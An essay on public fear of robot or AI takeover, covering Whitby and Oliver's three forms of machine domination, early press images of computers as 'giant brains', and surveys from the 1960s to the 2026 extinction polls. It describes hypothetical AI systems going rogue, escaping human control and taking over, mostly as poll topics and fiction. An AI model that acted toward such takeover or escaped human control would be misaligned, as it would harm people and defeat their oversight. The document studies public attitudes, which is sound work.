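# Public fear of robots that take over, and why researchers disagree about whether it is irrational

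## What it means to fear that machines will take over

The fear of a robot takeover is the fear that machines will come to rule the people who built them, and that people will be unable to take the power back. The fear is older than the computer, and pollsters have recorded versions of it since the 1960s. Researchers disagree about whether it is irrational. Some blame fiction and confusion. Others think the worry makes sense but comes much too early, or that it is a distorted picture of how far people already depend on computers. Some think the public understands the technology correctly and is right to be afraid. In this dispute, "robot" means any artificial agent that acts with some independence, whether it has a body or is a program running in a data centre.

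Quite different fears about AI sound alike. Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, had the polling firm YouGov ask 51,993 Americans about 20 possible harms from AI in November and December 2025. About 56% were at least somewhat worried about "cognitive dependency", in which people who rely on AI lose the ability to think for themselves. Far fewer worried about AI "going rogue". The news site The Decoder, in *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*, gives the figure as 27%, the lowest for any harm on the list.

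Fear of machines getting the upper hand can mean fear that an AI might go rogue or fear that people will let themselves become dependent on machines, and the two are easily confused in conversation. One respondent to Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* expected "a more dependent, less problem solving society", which could come about even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted. People who rely more on machines are also not more likely to fear them. In an older American poll by Monmouth University, 36% of people who relied on technology a great deal worried that AI could threaten the human race's existence, a smaller share than among people who relied on it less.

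### Three forms of domination

In a paper on how to avoid a takeover, Whitby and Oliver (2000), of the University of Sussex, distinguished three ways machines might come to dominate people.

Tyranny, the version familiar from films, means that robots directly exert power over people who never agreed to it. Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, and Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, both predicted something like this in the late 1990s. Whitby and Oliver thought it possible in principle but neither probable nor inevitable.

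In "cultural reliance", people care more about comfort than about directing their technology, so they become dependent on it and eventually surrender power more or less willingly. Whitby had earlier compared the attraction of this reliance to that of a warm electric blanket. It amounts to a takeover, even though nobody seized power, if people can no longer switch the machines off and manage without them, because the loss of power is then permanent. If they still can, even unhappily, their reliance is only a habit.

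Co-evolution is the hardest of the three to define. People and robots both change, in ways that make people more dependent or robots more useful, until one might reasonably talk of domination by the robots. In mild cases the result looks like tyranny or cultural reliance. In extreme cases human beings have changed so much that Whitby and Oliver considered prediction worthless. In *A metaphor*, the closing part of the paper, they consider chess as a picture of takeover and reject it, because chess has two sides, fixed rules and a single result. For co-evolution they imagine a game in which "Yoko" decides that white was the best choice after all, apparently a reference to Yoko Ono's chess set with only white pieces. They then ask, "Where's the takeover?" The question is fair, because nobody can say which side lost once the sides can't be told apart.

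### Takeover and overtaking

Whitby and Oliver also distinguished a takeover from an "over-take." Machines overtake people when they surpass them in some or all abilities, and take over when they hold power that people cannot recover. Their example of overtaking alone is an advanced culture of machines that removes itself from contact with humans. They dismissed distress at merely being surpassed as egotistical. That judgment is a little hasty, since people whom machines surpass may lose their livelihoods, but losing a livelihood is still a different complaint from living under tyranny.

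Many people seem to expect machines to surpass human intelligence without fearing that they will take over. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 adult US citizens in February and March 2026, 65% said that some technology was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so. Only 40% were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. At least a quarter of the sample therefore held the first view without reporting concern about extinction. The comparison is rough, because extinction is not the same as takeover, and some respondents may have had nuclear weapons in mind when YouGov asked about "a technology".

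Machines could also take over without becoming more intelligent than people. Cultural reliance could become complete even if machines were less intelligent than their users, provided that nobody remembered how to do the work without them. Anyone who argues that machines will rule because they will be more intelligent must therefore also assume that superior intelligence brings power. Warwick asserted this, but Whitby and Oliver did not accept it.

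### Literal and metaphorical dependence

Dependence on computers can also be literal or metaphorical. It is literal when an activity cannot continue if the computer stops, as when a hospital pharmacy cannot dispense drugs during an outage. People are speaking metaphorically when they say computers rule or enslave them but mean habit, rules, or the power other people exercise through machines. A clerk who complains that the computer won't let her issue a refund is usually complaining about the manager who set the refund policy.

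Pollsters can at least ask about literal dependence. Anthropic asked its respondents how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. Only about a fifth of the 56% who worried about cognitive dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of the 44% who did not worry. Roughly a quarter of the whole sample therefore expected significant disruption, and more than half of those people were not worried about dependency.

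Anthropic concludes that the fear is mostly "anticipatory", but people may instead have been worrying about others. A teacher who could easily do without AI could still have good reason to worry about their students. In an earlier Anthropic study of 81,000 Claude users, educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average user to say they had seen people's minds atrophy first-hand, presumably their students'. Educators were also among the most worried occupations in the 2025 poll.

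Metaphorical dependence is harder to detect because people describe it in the language of takeover. *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972) reports on interviews with 1,030 Canadians that the Social Survey Research Centre carried out for the federal government in June 1971. Of those interviewed, 28% agreed that computers "will take over our personal lives", but only 14% thought that computers could think the way humans can. At least half of the people who expected computers to take over therefore did not believe that computers could think like humans.

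The Centre's researchers also ran a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers tend to go together. Respondents who agreed that computers would take over also tended to agree that people were going too far with computers, that individuals were "just becoming numbers", and that computers would cause unemployment, threaten family life and make people think less. The researchers named this cluster "Depersonalization/Loss of Control". In discussion groups and interviews in Montreal in late 1970, they had already heard fears of "robots" taking over, along with fears of loneliness, idle leisure and mental laziness. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that many respondents who spoke of a takeover meant something more like bureaucracy. People who just dislike computers would agree with any complaint about them, which would produce the same cluster.

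Other surveys from the period can be misread in the same way. In Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), 92% of adults agreed that a person "cannot escape the influence of computers". Although that wording suggests captivity, only 37% agreed that computers dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number, so more than half of the adults thought the influence of computers was inescapable but did not agree that it was dehumanizing. Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson, journalism researchers at the University of Texas, cite a national study in which a little over half of the sample thought that computers were dehumanizing people and making them overly dependent, while an even larger share believed computers would improve life. Dehumanization and overdependence are separate complaints, and a person could easily accept one and reject the other.

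A metaphorical fear may still be about something real. According to a passage from the computer-book publisher O'Reilly, fear of technology is often fear of what "they" will do with it, where "they" are governments and businesses that people imagine as machines running by themselves. People who fear "the computer" in this sense may be right that they are losing power, and wrong only about who is gaining it.

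### What "irrational" can mean

People who call a fear irrational mean at least one of three things: that its object is not dangerous, that the fear is out of proportion to the evidence, or that it does no good.

Philosophers of emotion call a fear fitting if its object really is dangerous, because to fear something is to take it to be dangerous. Fear of a harmless house spider is unfitting, however natural it feels. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned against concluding that an emotion is unfitting merely because it would be wrong to feel it. A cruel joke can still be funny. Likewise, a fear can be fitting even if it is bad for the person who has it or for everybody else.

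A fear is proportionate when its strength matches how likely and how large the harm looks on the evidence available at the time. Fear of flying is fitting, because aeroplanes do crash, but weeks of dread before a routine flight are out of proportion to the risk. If a man panics about a gas leak for no reason and there turns out to be one, his fear was fitting, but the evidence he had didn't support it.

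Takeover is hard to judge by this test because the possible harm is so large. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of eight million lives. Two people can therefore agree that the worst sort of takeover is very unlikely and still disagree about how much fear it deserves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* lists old worries about technology that help to separate whether a fear is correct from how much it matters. The worry that trains were too fast for souls was mistaken. The worry that digital technology would destroy the photographic film industry was correct but of moderate importance, and the worry that cars would kill children was correct and serious.

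The complaint that a fear does no good is about its consequences. Whitby and Oliver made this kind of complaint when they compared humanity's situation to a smothered mate, the chess position in which a king cannot escape because its own pieces hem it in. They suggested that humanity might lose in a similar way, by curtailing AI research out of unreasonable fear and so missing an opportunity. Even if they were right about the research, the harm a fear does would not show whether the danger exists.

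A fear can pass one of these tests and fail another. A patient with an incurable disease may have a fitting and proportionate fear, even though it changes nothing. A child's fear of a monster in the pond is unfitting, but it may well save her from drowning.

Researchers do not always keep the tests separate. The Social Survey Research Centre advised the Canadian government that fears caused by ignorance could be changed, but that fears that were "well-founded or deeply-rooted in the psyche" probably could not. This grouping made some sense for officials wondering whether the public would accept computer terminals at home, since a publicity campaign would struggle to change either kind of fear. But it is confused as a judgement about rationality, because a well-founded fear is correct, while a deeply rooted one may only be persistent.

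People who call the fear of takeover premature grant that a takeover is possible in principle but say it is too far off to deserve attention now. Unlike a charge of misfit, the same argument can be sound in one decade and false in the next. Whether it is sound also depends on how long the preparations would take. A danger thirty years away needs no attention today if five years would be enough to deal with it, but it is urgent if the work needs forty. "Anticipatory", Anthropic's word for the fear of dependency, is therefore not in itself a criticism, since most useful fears are anticipatory.

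### The early stories

Much of the imagery in this dispute comes from stories older than the computer. In the Jewish legend of the golem of Prague, a clay figure comes to life to protect the city's Jews, then escapes control, though people manage to stop it. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the artificial being kills several people close to his maker. Zimmerman (2026), in an essay on these myths for *Palladium* magazine, is wrong to write that the creature "overpowers humanity". Victor Frankenstein only fears a takeover, and refuses to build the creature a mate because their offspring might threaten the human species. Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that bans machinery as a precaution. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), artificial workers revolt and slaughter nearly all of humanity, and in doing so lose the secret of making more of themselves. The play introduced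 the word "robot", from *robota*, a Slavonic word for forced labour. Chandler, in *Imagining Futures, Dramatizing Fears*, sorts the fears in such fiction into four kinds: knowing too much, losing control, losing our souls, and supplantation. Only losing control and supplantation come close to takeover as pollsters usually describe it. Zimmerman concludes that people fear technology will make them lose control of themselves, which is closer to the worry about dependency. Isaac Asimov, whose own robot stories were friendlier, called the fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers the "Frankenstein complex".

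## How people saw computers from the 1950s to the 1990s

### Giant brains

In February 1946 the US Army and the University of Pennsylvania invited reporters to see ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic calculator that the university's engineers had developed in secret during the war. Arthur Burks, a mathematician on the project, pushed a button and ENIAC added 5,000 numbers in one second. Then he had it calculate the path of an artillery shell, which took 20 seconds. The shell would have taken 30 seconds to land, and a person needed three days to do the same calculation.

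The next day's newspapers called ENIAC a "robot brain", a "mental giant" and a "mechanical Einstein". Time's article *Eniac* described it as "the latest and greatest mechanical brain", and the Los Alamos Times called it "a mathematical Frankenstein".

Dianne Martin, a computer scientist at George Washington University, believed that headlines about early computers shaped public opinion of the machines for decades. She argued this in "The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine" (1993) and again in *ENIAC* (1995). For the 1995 paper, she examined the headlines of 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947, and sorted them by whether they called the machine a brain, a robot, a person, a calculator or a computer. She also collected the engineers' attempts to correct the press. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's inventors, told the Baltimore Sun that the machine did not replace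 original human thinking. When the London Times ran the headline "An Electronic Brain", the physicist Douglas Hartree wrote in to complain. The paper printed his letter under a headline that called the term misleading, but British papers kept using it.

The headlines resemble what people later told pollsters, but this is weaker evidence that they shaped opinion than Martin suggests. Her clippings came from the inventors' own papers, which had survived among the documents of a lawsuit, and she had to assume that the clippings were representative. The longest of her five lists consists of headlines that called ENIAC a calculator or a computer. The coverage was also overwhelmingly admiring. Readers who believed it would have concluded that the machine was quicker than Einstein and would soon improve the weather forecast. That is a belief that machines can outperform people, and readers would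 have had to get the idea of a takeover from somewhere else. Martin thought the main effect was inflated hope, followed by disappointment and some distrust.

Journalists also had help from scientists. In *Imagining the thinking machine*, Natale and Ballatore (2017) object that Martin made researchers look more cautious than they were. They screened about 1,800 articles in Scientific American and New Scientist, mostly from the 1950s to the early 1970s, and read about 200 closely. Researchers writing in both magazines made the same comparisons as the newspapers. In 1950 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter suggested that computer designers had unknowingly copied their own brains.

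Martin counts Alan Turing among the people who tried to calm the press, because of a 1946 newspaper interview, but it is doubtful that he supports her argument. Good (1962) wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that Turing's later article on whether computers could think answered many philosophical objections and probably encouraged people to write programs that learn.

It is harder to know what ordinary people felt in the 1950s, because much of the evidence is about what others expected them to feel. When CBS used the UNIVAC computer to forecast the 1952 presidential election, its director of news gave the machine a personality because he suspected viewers weren't ready for too much high technology. The presenter chatted to a teletype in the studio while the real computer was in Philadelphia. The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) quoted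 experts who worried about robots "going insane" or serving another Hitler or Stalin, then assured readers that the men who built robots "do not share these terrors". In CBS's *The Thinking Machine*, the presenter suggested that the computer might matter more than the atomic bomb, and the scientists on the programme disagreed about whether machines could think.

Cartoons are probably a better guide to what worried people about computers, since a cartoonist needs readers to recognize the worry. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes the boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases from the 1950s and 1960s that the historian Charles Yood found in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, a boss shouts at an employee that the company doesn't pay him to think, because it has an electronic brain for that. In another, an executive gazes fondly at the button that does his old job. Both cartoons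 are about losing work or status, and neither shows a machine with goals of its own.

Even the worry about jobs was mostly wrong in the short run. Yood cites a 1961 government study of 20 companies that had installed large computers. Only nine of the 2,800 affected employees were laid off. He adds that this figure makes the companies look better than they were, because some moved staff elsewhere and waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant.

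### What IBM told its customers

According to a familiar story, IBM's researchers wrote programs in the late 1950s that played checkers and chess and proved geometry theorems. Customers found thinking machines threatening, so the company dropped the research and told everybody that a computer does only what its programmers tell it. The usual source is Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think* (1979). *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from National Chengchi University in Taiwan, quotes the relevant page and remarks that books on the history of AI are cryptic about the episode.

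McCorduck describes two separate complaints. Stockholders challenged IBM's president, T. J. Watson Jr., over money "wasted on playing games". Sales executives worried that customers would find the machines too psychologically threatening to buy, and they responded with a hard-sell campaign that portrayed the computer as a "quick moron". In the familiar story, the sales executives' worry is the reason the research ended, but McCorduck does not say so in that passage.

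IBM lost enthusiasm for AI but did not abandon it. According to National Academies Press' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, an internal report from about 1960 took a strong position against broad support for the field. Work on checkers and chess continued, however, and IBM later invested in speech recognition. According to NCCU, Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, left to join IBM's competitors in Europe after the company suspended its AI projects. If he did, he did not leave quickly, because in October 1964 Fortune magazine still described him as a consultant to IBM's director of research.

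It is quite believable that IBM ran the "quick moron" advertising campaign, but the evidence that frightened customers ended IBM's research is much weaker. The advertising fits Yood's conclusion, based on IBM's archives rather than on McCorduck, that the business-machine industry ran a full-scale public relations campaign against the image of the electronic brain, which included testimony before Congress. In his account, the industry mainly wanted to persuade people that computers would not destroy jobs.

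The reassurance that computers do only what they are programmed to do was never a very good argument. Creative Computing (1977) quotes an AI researcher who called this claim "indubitably true" but said that none of the usual conclusions follow from it. In this researcher's view, people also think and learn because of a program, which they inherit and which experience then changes. A computer that learned to think would still be following its program. Samuel lost to his own checkers program even though it did what he had written it to do.

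### Fortune's three fears

*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long feature in Fortune, offers a more careful version of the reassurance. Burck began with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster, and wrote that the computer had made these old fears more immediate. He then named three fears that he thought covered the rest: that computers would cause intolerable unemployment, that they would become intelligent enough to leave most people in a humiliating position, and that people would hand important moral and social decisions to computers because computers made decisions so neatly. Nobody in the article predicts that machines will seize power.

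Burck dismissed the fear of unemployment in a few lines. He took the fear of inferiority more seriously, because some of the leading researchers thought machines would surpass people. In 1957 Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and with three years left he stood by it. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. Marvin Minsky of MIT expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years, but neither he nor Simon comes across as worried.

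Arthur Samuel argued that people will necessarily stay in control of intelligent machines, because teaching a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than the machine itself will have. He had already debated the mathematician Norbert Wiener about whether machines could escape their makers' control. Samuel said his checkers program beat him only because it was faster and more accurate and never forgot anything. He allowed that somebody might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, and that it might act independently of people, but he thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

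Burck backed this up with an estimate that a copy of the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. He got the arithmetic wrong. He gives the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which at those prices comes to about $10.5 billion, roughly a hundred-millionth of his figure. Readers who took comfort from his estimate were therefore relying on a mistake, but Samuel's doubt was still reasonable at the time, because engineers in 1964 did not know how to build a copy of the brain at any price.

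The best part of the article is about handing decisions over to computers. The psychologist Ulric Neisser told Burck that if machines really thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. But computers had no emotions, and they pursued a single goal and ignored everything else. That was harmless in engineering but dangerous in social, military or moral decisions, where people care about many things at once. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had given the example, in Science, of a computer that plots a highway from physical measurements and ignores the ugliness the road will cause. They also worried that military computers would react too fast for the officers nominally in charge to make any judgment.

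Burck found these warnings one-sided, though he granted that only fools would ignore them. His main reply was that most computers belonged to businesses, and that a business that let a machine do its thinking would lose to smarter competitors. This is a fair answer about businesses, but it doesn't address Johnson and Kobler's examples, highways and missiles, because a highway department has no competitors and a country might discover its mistake only in a war.

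### Useful and awesome at once

The earliest national survey in this literature is by Robert S. Lee, who published it in 1970 as "Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution". Martin dates the survey itself to 1963, a year before Burck's article, and so do Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson (1987) in *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies*. The Americans surveyed had therefore mostly encountered computers through newspapers, films and the occasional bill.

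Lee found two attitudes towards computers. One was to see the computer as a beneficial tool. The other was to see it as something like an independent thinking being, and to feel awe and a sense of inferiority towards it. Martin quotes five of the statements that express the second attitude: computers can think as a human being does, they make you feel machines can be smarter than people, there is no limit to what they can do, they are "kind of strange and frightening", and they stagger the imagination.

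The two attitudes were independent, so knowing a person's position on one barely helped predict their position on the other. Suppose that 80% of people think computers are useful and 40% are in awe of them. If the attitudes are independent, 40% of the people who find computers useful are also in awe of them, as are 40% of everyone else, so about a third of the population holds both views. If the attitudes were opposites, the awestruck would come mainly from the 20% who saw no use in computers.

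This means that whether people like or dislike computers doesn't reliably show whether they fear them. Somebody who welcomes a computer at the bank may still find it uncanny. This also suggests why a campaign like IBM's might not have achieved much, since an advertiser can convince people that computers are useful without making them seem any less strange. Lee's survey can't show whether the campaign failed, though, because nobody had asked the same questions before the campaign started.

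Awe is also different from fear of a takeover. Of the five statements that Martin quotes, only one mentions fright, and none mentions machines having power over people. Most are about machines surpassing people, so a respondent could have agreed with all five without expecting machines to take over.

### The surveys of the 1970s

In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), which represented computing professionals, ran a national survey with Time magazine. Of those surveyed, 54% agreed that computers dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number, and 40% disagreed. Reese and colleagues noted that most respondents complained of dehumanization and overdependence, and that most also expected computers to improve life. At least some respondents must have held both opinions, because two majorities of the same sample overlap. An engineering magazine's 1972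 report on a national survey, very likely the same one, was titled *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns*.

A year later, the political scientists Todd La Porte and Daniel Metlay asked a random sample of 980 Californians whether various technologies had made life better or worse. *They Watch and Wonder* (La Porte and Metlay, 1973) reports that 64% thought automated factories had made life better and 19% thought worse, compared with 49% and 46% for atomic weapons. Automation was much less popular than household appliances, which 93% approved of, but few Californians saw it as a threat. Across all five technologies, people with the lowest incomes were about twice as likely as those with the highest to think technology had made life worse.

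David Ahl asked some of the AFIPS questions again between February and July 1975 and reported the results in the hobbyist magazine Creative Computing. The share of adults who agreed that computers dehumanize society had apparently fallen from 54% to 37%, while the share who thought the influence of computers was inescapable had hardly changed. Ahl concluded that people felt unable to escape computers but not particularly threatened by them.

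The 17-point drop may not reflect a real change in opinion. Ahl surveyed 843 people in the United States and Germany, who were not a representative sample of either country. About a third had training or experience in using computers. He wrote that 36% were young people, but Creative Computing's table lists 300 adults and 543 young people, so 36% is the adult share. In a random sample of 300, chance could shift the result by five or six points either way. The drop is too large to be explained by chance alone, but it could easily come from surveying different kinds of people.

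Ahl's figures show how opinions combined among the people he asked. About 73% of the adults agreed that a computer is a tool just like a hammer or lathe, and 92% thought its influence was inescapable, so at least 64% must have believed both. The two beliefs are consistent, since these adults apparently saw the machine as a tool and its spread through society as something beyond their control.

Young people viewed computers more negatively than adults in some respects. About 40% agreed that computers dehumanize, only slightly more than among adults, but just 31% disagreed, compared with half of adults. They were also less willing to see the computer as just a tool. Ahl suggested that they were more fearful because they expected computers to take over some human decisions, although none of his questions tested this. But only 67% thought the influence of computers was inescapable, which Creative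 Computing attributed to a perhaps naive belief that one can always drop out.

### Australia, Texas and the end of the century

By the early 1980s many people worked with computers, and some had one at home. In 1983 P. R. Morrison published a survey of Australians, which Martin dates to 1981. Respondents were very concerned that computers would put people out of work and dehumanize them, and they were uneasy about how much control computers could have over their lives. Morrison thought that attitudes might have changed since Lee's study, which had found that people saw computers as useful and felt awe at them. But Lee had studied Americans in the 1960s, so the difference could be due to the country, the date or both. Respondents who were uneasy about control may also have been complaining about employers or officials who used computers.

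Reese and colleagues interviewed 1,076 Texans by telephone in early 1984 about new communication technologies, such as interactive cable television. About 52% thought the government could use the technology to invade people's privacy, and 58% thought it would give them greater control over what they watched and read. The researchers found no strong tendency for people to be consistently optimistic or pessimistic across five such questions, which supports the idea that hopes and fears about technology don't lie on a single scale. Older people were more pessimistic on most of the questions, the reverse of what Ahl had found among his readers nine years earlier.

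Martin maintained that the image of the computer as an awesome thinking machine survived all of this. She cites the surveys of 1963, 1971 and 1981, and an American one that Turnipseed and Burns published in 1991, and says that a significant number of people in each still saw computers that way. She gives no percentages, so her summary shows that the belief persisted but not how common it was. According to Natale and Ballatore, Martin wrote in 1993 that the myth lost credibility once computers reached ordinary workplaces in the early 1970s and shrank further over the next two decades, while its negative versions held on best. If that is right, working with computers reduced people's wonder sooner than their worry. Confirming this would require answers to the same questions from comparable samples over those thirty years.

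## What people say they fear today

### The American polls of September 2026

In September 2026, several American pollsters asked people whether AI might destroy humanity. Current and former Anthropic employees had just publicly warned that it could, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. Many respondents had probably heard about the danger that month from the people building the technology.

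Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for the news site Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico added these together and announced that 63% say AI "could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. This paraphrase is loose because it leaves out people who see a small risk, who also believe AI could destroy humanity, and understates the view of those who think it almost certain.

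Harris and Trump voters differed less than one might expect, given that President Trump has dismissed such warnings. About 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60% of Trump voters. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of each group thought destruction almost certain. Most of the gap came from the next answer down, "significant" risk, which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose.

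In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, Quinnipiac University asked a national sample of adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 73% were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%), while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

Quinnipiac then asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Humans using AI were the greater concern for 52%, and autonomous agents for 33%. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 40% of the sample had that concern but did not choose autonomous agents. Many of them may have been thinking of terrorists or governments. Someone can fear for human survival because a person might use AI to build a plague, without fearing that machines will take over.

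CBS News got a similar result from a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using the models to do harm. Unlike Quinnipiac, CBS did not make respondents choose between the two worries.

About 74% of respondents told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who said the technology could kill everyone believed it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products.

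### "Likely", "risk" and "concern"

Two other polls from 2026 asked about extinction in different words. Lakshya Jain polled 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June, before the September warnings. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults to rate several possible consequences of AI's growth, and 33% saw a high risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

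| What respondents said about AI and human survival | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| It is "almost certain" that AI will destroy humanity | 17% | Politico, September |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | Jain, May to June |
| There is a high risk of extinction | 33% | ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, October |
| There is at least a significant risk | 37% | Politico, September |
| Very concerned about a threat to survival | 38% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |
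| There is at least a moderate risk | 63% | Politico, September |
| At least somewhat concerned about a threat to survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |

This table supports both the claim that a sixth of Americans expect AI to destroy humanity and the claim that three-quarters fear it might. The answers differ so much because the questions measure different things. People asked whether extinction is "likely" have to judge its probability, and most would use the word only for something with at least an even chance. People asked about "risk" can combine how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be. "Concern" is a feeling, and a person could be very concerned about extinction while putting its chance at 2%.

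It is difficult to tell from these polls whether the public's fear is proportionate. Calling the 73% hysterical assumes they think extinction is probable, which Quinnipiac didn't ask them. The 17% who told Politico that destruction was almost certain did say how likely they thought it was, so they are easier to accuse of exaggeration.

Older British figures have the same problem. In 2016 the British Science Association published a poll in which 36% of respondents thought the development of AI posed a threat to the long-term survival of humanity. Ten years later, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. Fear has probably grown in the meantime, but the difference between the two polls is a poor measure of how much, because they come from different countries and used different wording.

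Answers to general questions about AI also depend on wording, especially the share that is positive. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys that had recruited their respondents at random. Pew offered a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 55% said more harm and 34% more good. The October poll by ABC, the Post and Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society, and 57% said bad and 42% good. Across these three questions, the positive share ranges from 9% to 42%, while the negative share varies by only five points. Apparently, Americans who answer positively when there is no middle option would often have preferred to say "both".

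Pew Research Center has asked its question every year since 2021, which makes it the best available record of change. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. AI became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, so worry about it does not simply rise with what it can do. The warnings of September 2026 also did little to change general opinion. In Quinnipiac's polls, 55% said in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 53% said so in September.

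Roser left out polls of opt-in panels, which anyone can join. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. Careless or joking answers distort estimates most when the opinion is rare and extreme. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so the same caution applies to the CBS poll and to YouGov's large survey for Anthropic, and it may apply to Politico's 17%. Opt-in panels can't explain all of the reported fear, because the ABC, Post and Ipsos poll used a randomly recruited panel and still found that a third of Americans saw a high risk of extinction.

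### Fears that people volunteer

Far fewer people say they fear rogue AI when pollsters ask about it alongside other harms. AI going rogue was the least common worry in Anthropic's survey of late 2025, and extinction came last among the risks that ABC, the Post and Ipsos asked about in October 2026. In the October poll, the share who saw a high risk was about 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for many jobs disappearing, 54% for greater economic inequality and 33% for extinction.

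Dependence, by contrast, ranks high on these lists. In the October poll, 62% of people, and 67% of those under 50, saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, which is close to what Whitby and Oliver called cultural reliance. In both surveys, about twice as many people worried about losing independent thought as about machines turning against them. Fear of dependence is also less partisan. Among Democrats, 68% saw a high risk of it, compared with 55% of Republicans, a gap of 13 points. For extinction the gap was 16 points, even though far fewer people in either party saw a high risk (40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans).

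The list may account for some of the difference. Extinction may look remote to someone who has just rated hacking and unemployment, while a Quinnipiac respondent asked about human survival has to judge how worried to be without that comparison. But the timing and wording also differed. Anthropic asked its question about nine months before the September warnings, and "going rogue" is narrower than a threat to survival.

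People reveal more when they raise a fear unprompted. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who took part in the poll, which was run by the Associated Press and NORC. His first concern was his job, and he could picture self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night. He also mentioned *Terminator*, the film "where the robots came back and killed everybody", but as something other people relate to. In the same poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. If Theusch is typical, both answers could come from the same people, who would bring up jobs themselves and agree about human control when asked.

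For *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome*, Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues asked 335 people in Britain and Japan to describe in their own words how they felt about humanoid robots becoming widespread in society. The researchers sorted the negative answers into two groups. The first covered harm to people's minds and social lives, such as laziness, unemployment or less human contact. The second covered everything else, including physical danger, maintenance costs and simple alarm ("Scares the life out of me!"). Despite the study's title, fear of a robot revolt did not get its own category. Some answers in the second group may have expressed that fear, but it can hardly have dominated what people wrote.

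Academic researchers have rarely asked about this fear either. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI published since 2011 and found that almost none of the empirical ones covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. Most of the studies were about existing uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis and facial recognition. People tended to support AI that added to human abilities and to distrust AI that replaced human judgment. As a result, most of what is known about public fear of takeover comes from opinion pollsters, who ask one or two questions, usually when the subject is in the news.

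### How psychologists measure the fear

A single poll question is a crude measure of fear because a respondent may misread it or answer on a whim. Psychologists instead write several statements about the same feeling, ask people to rate how much they agree with each, and add up the ratings. They also use factor analysis to check that the ratings for different statements tend to rise and fall together.

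The best-known questionnaire on attitudes toward robots is the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, which Tatsuya Nomura and his colleagues in Japan developed in the early 2000s. They collected people's own remarks about robots, turned them into statements, and ran factor analyses on the answers from large Japanese samples. The usual English version includes the statements "I feel that if I depend on robots too much, something bad might happen" and "I feel that in the future society will be dominated by robots."

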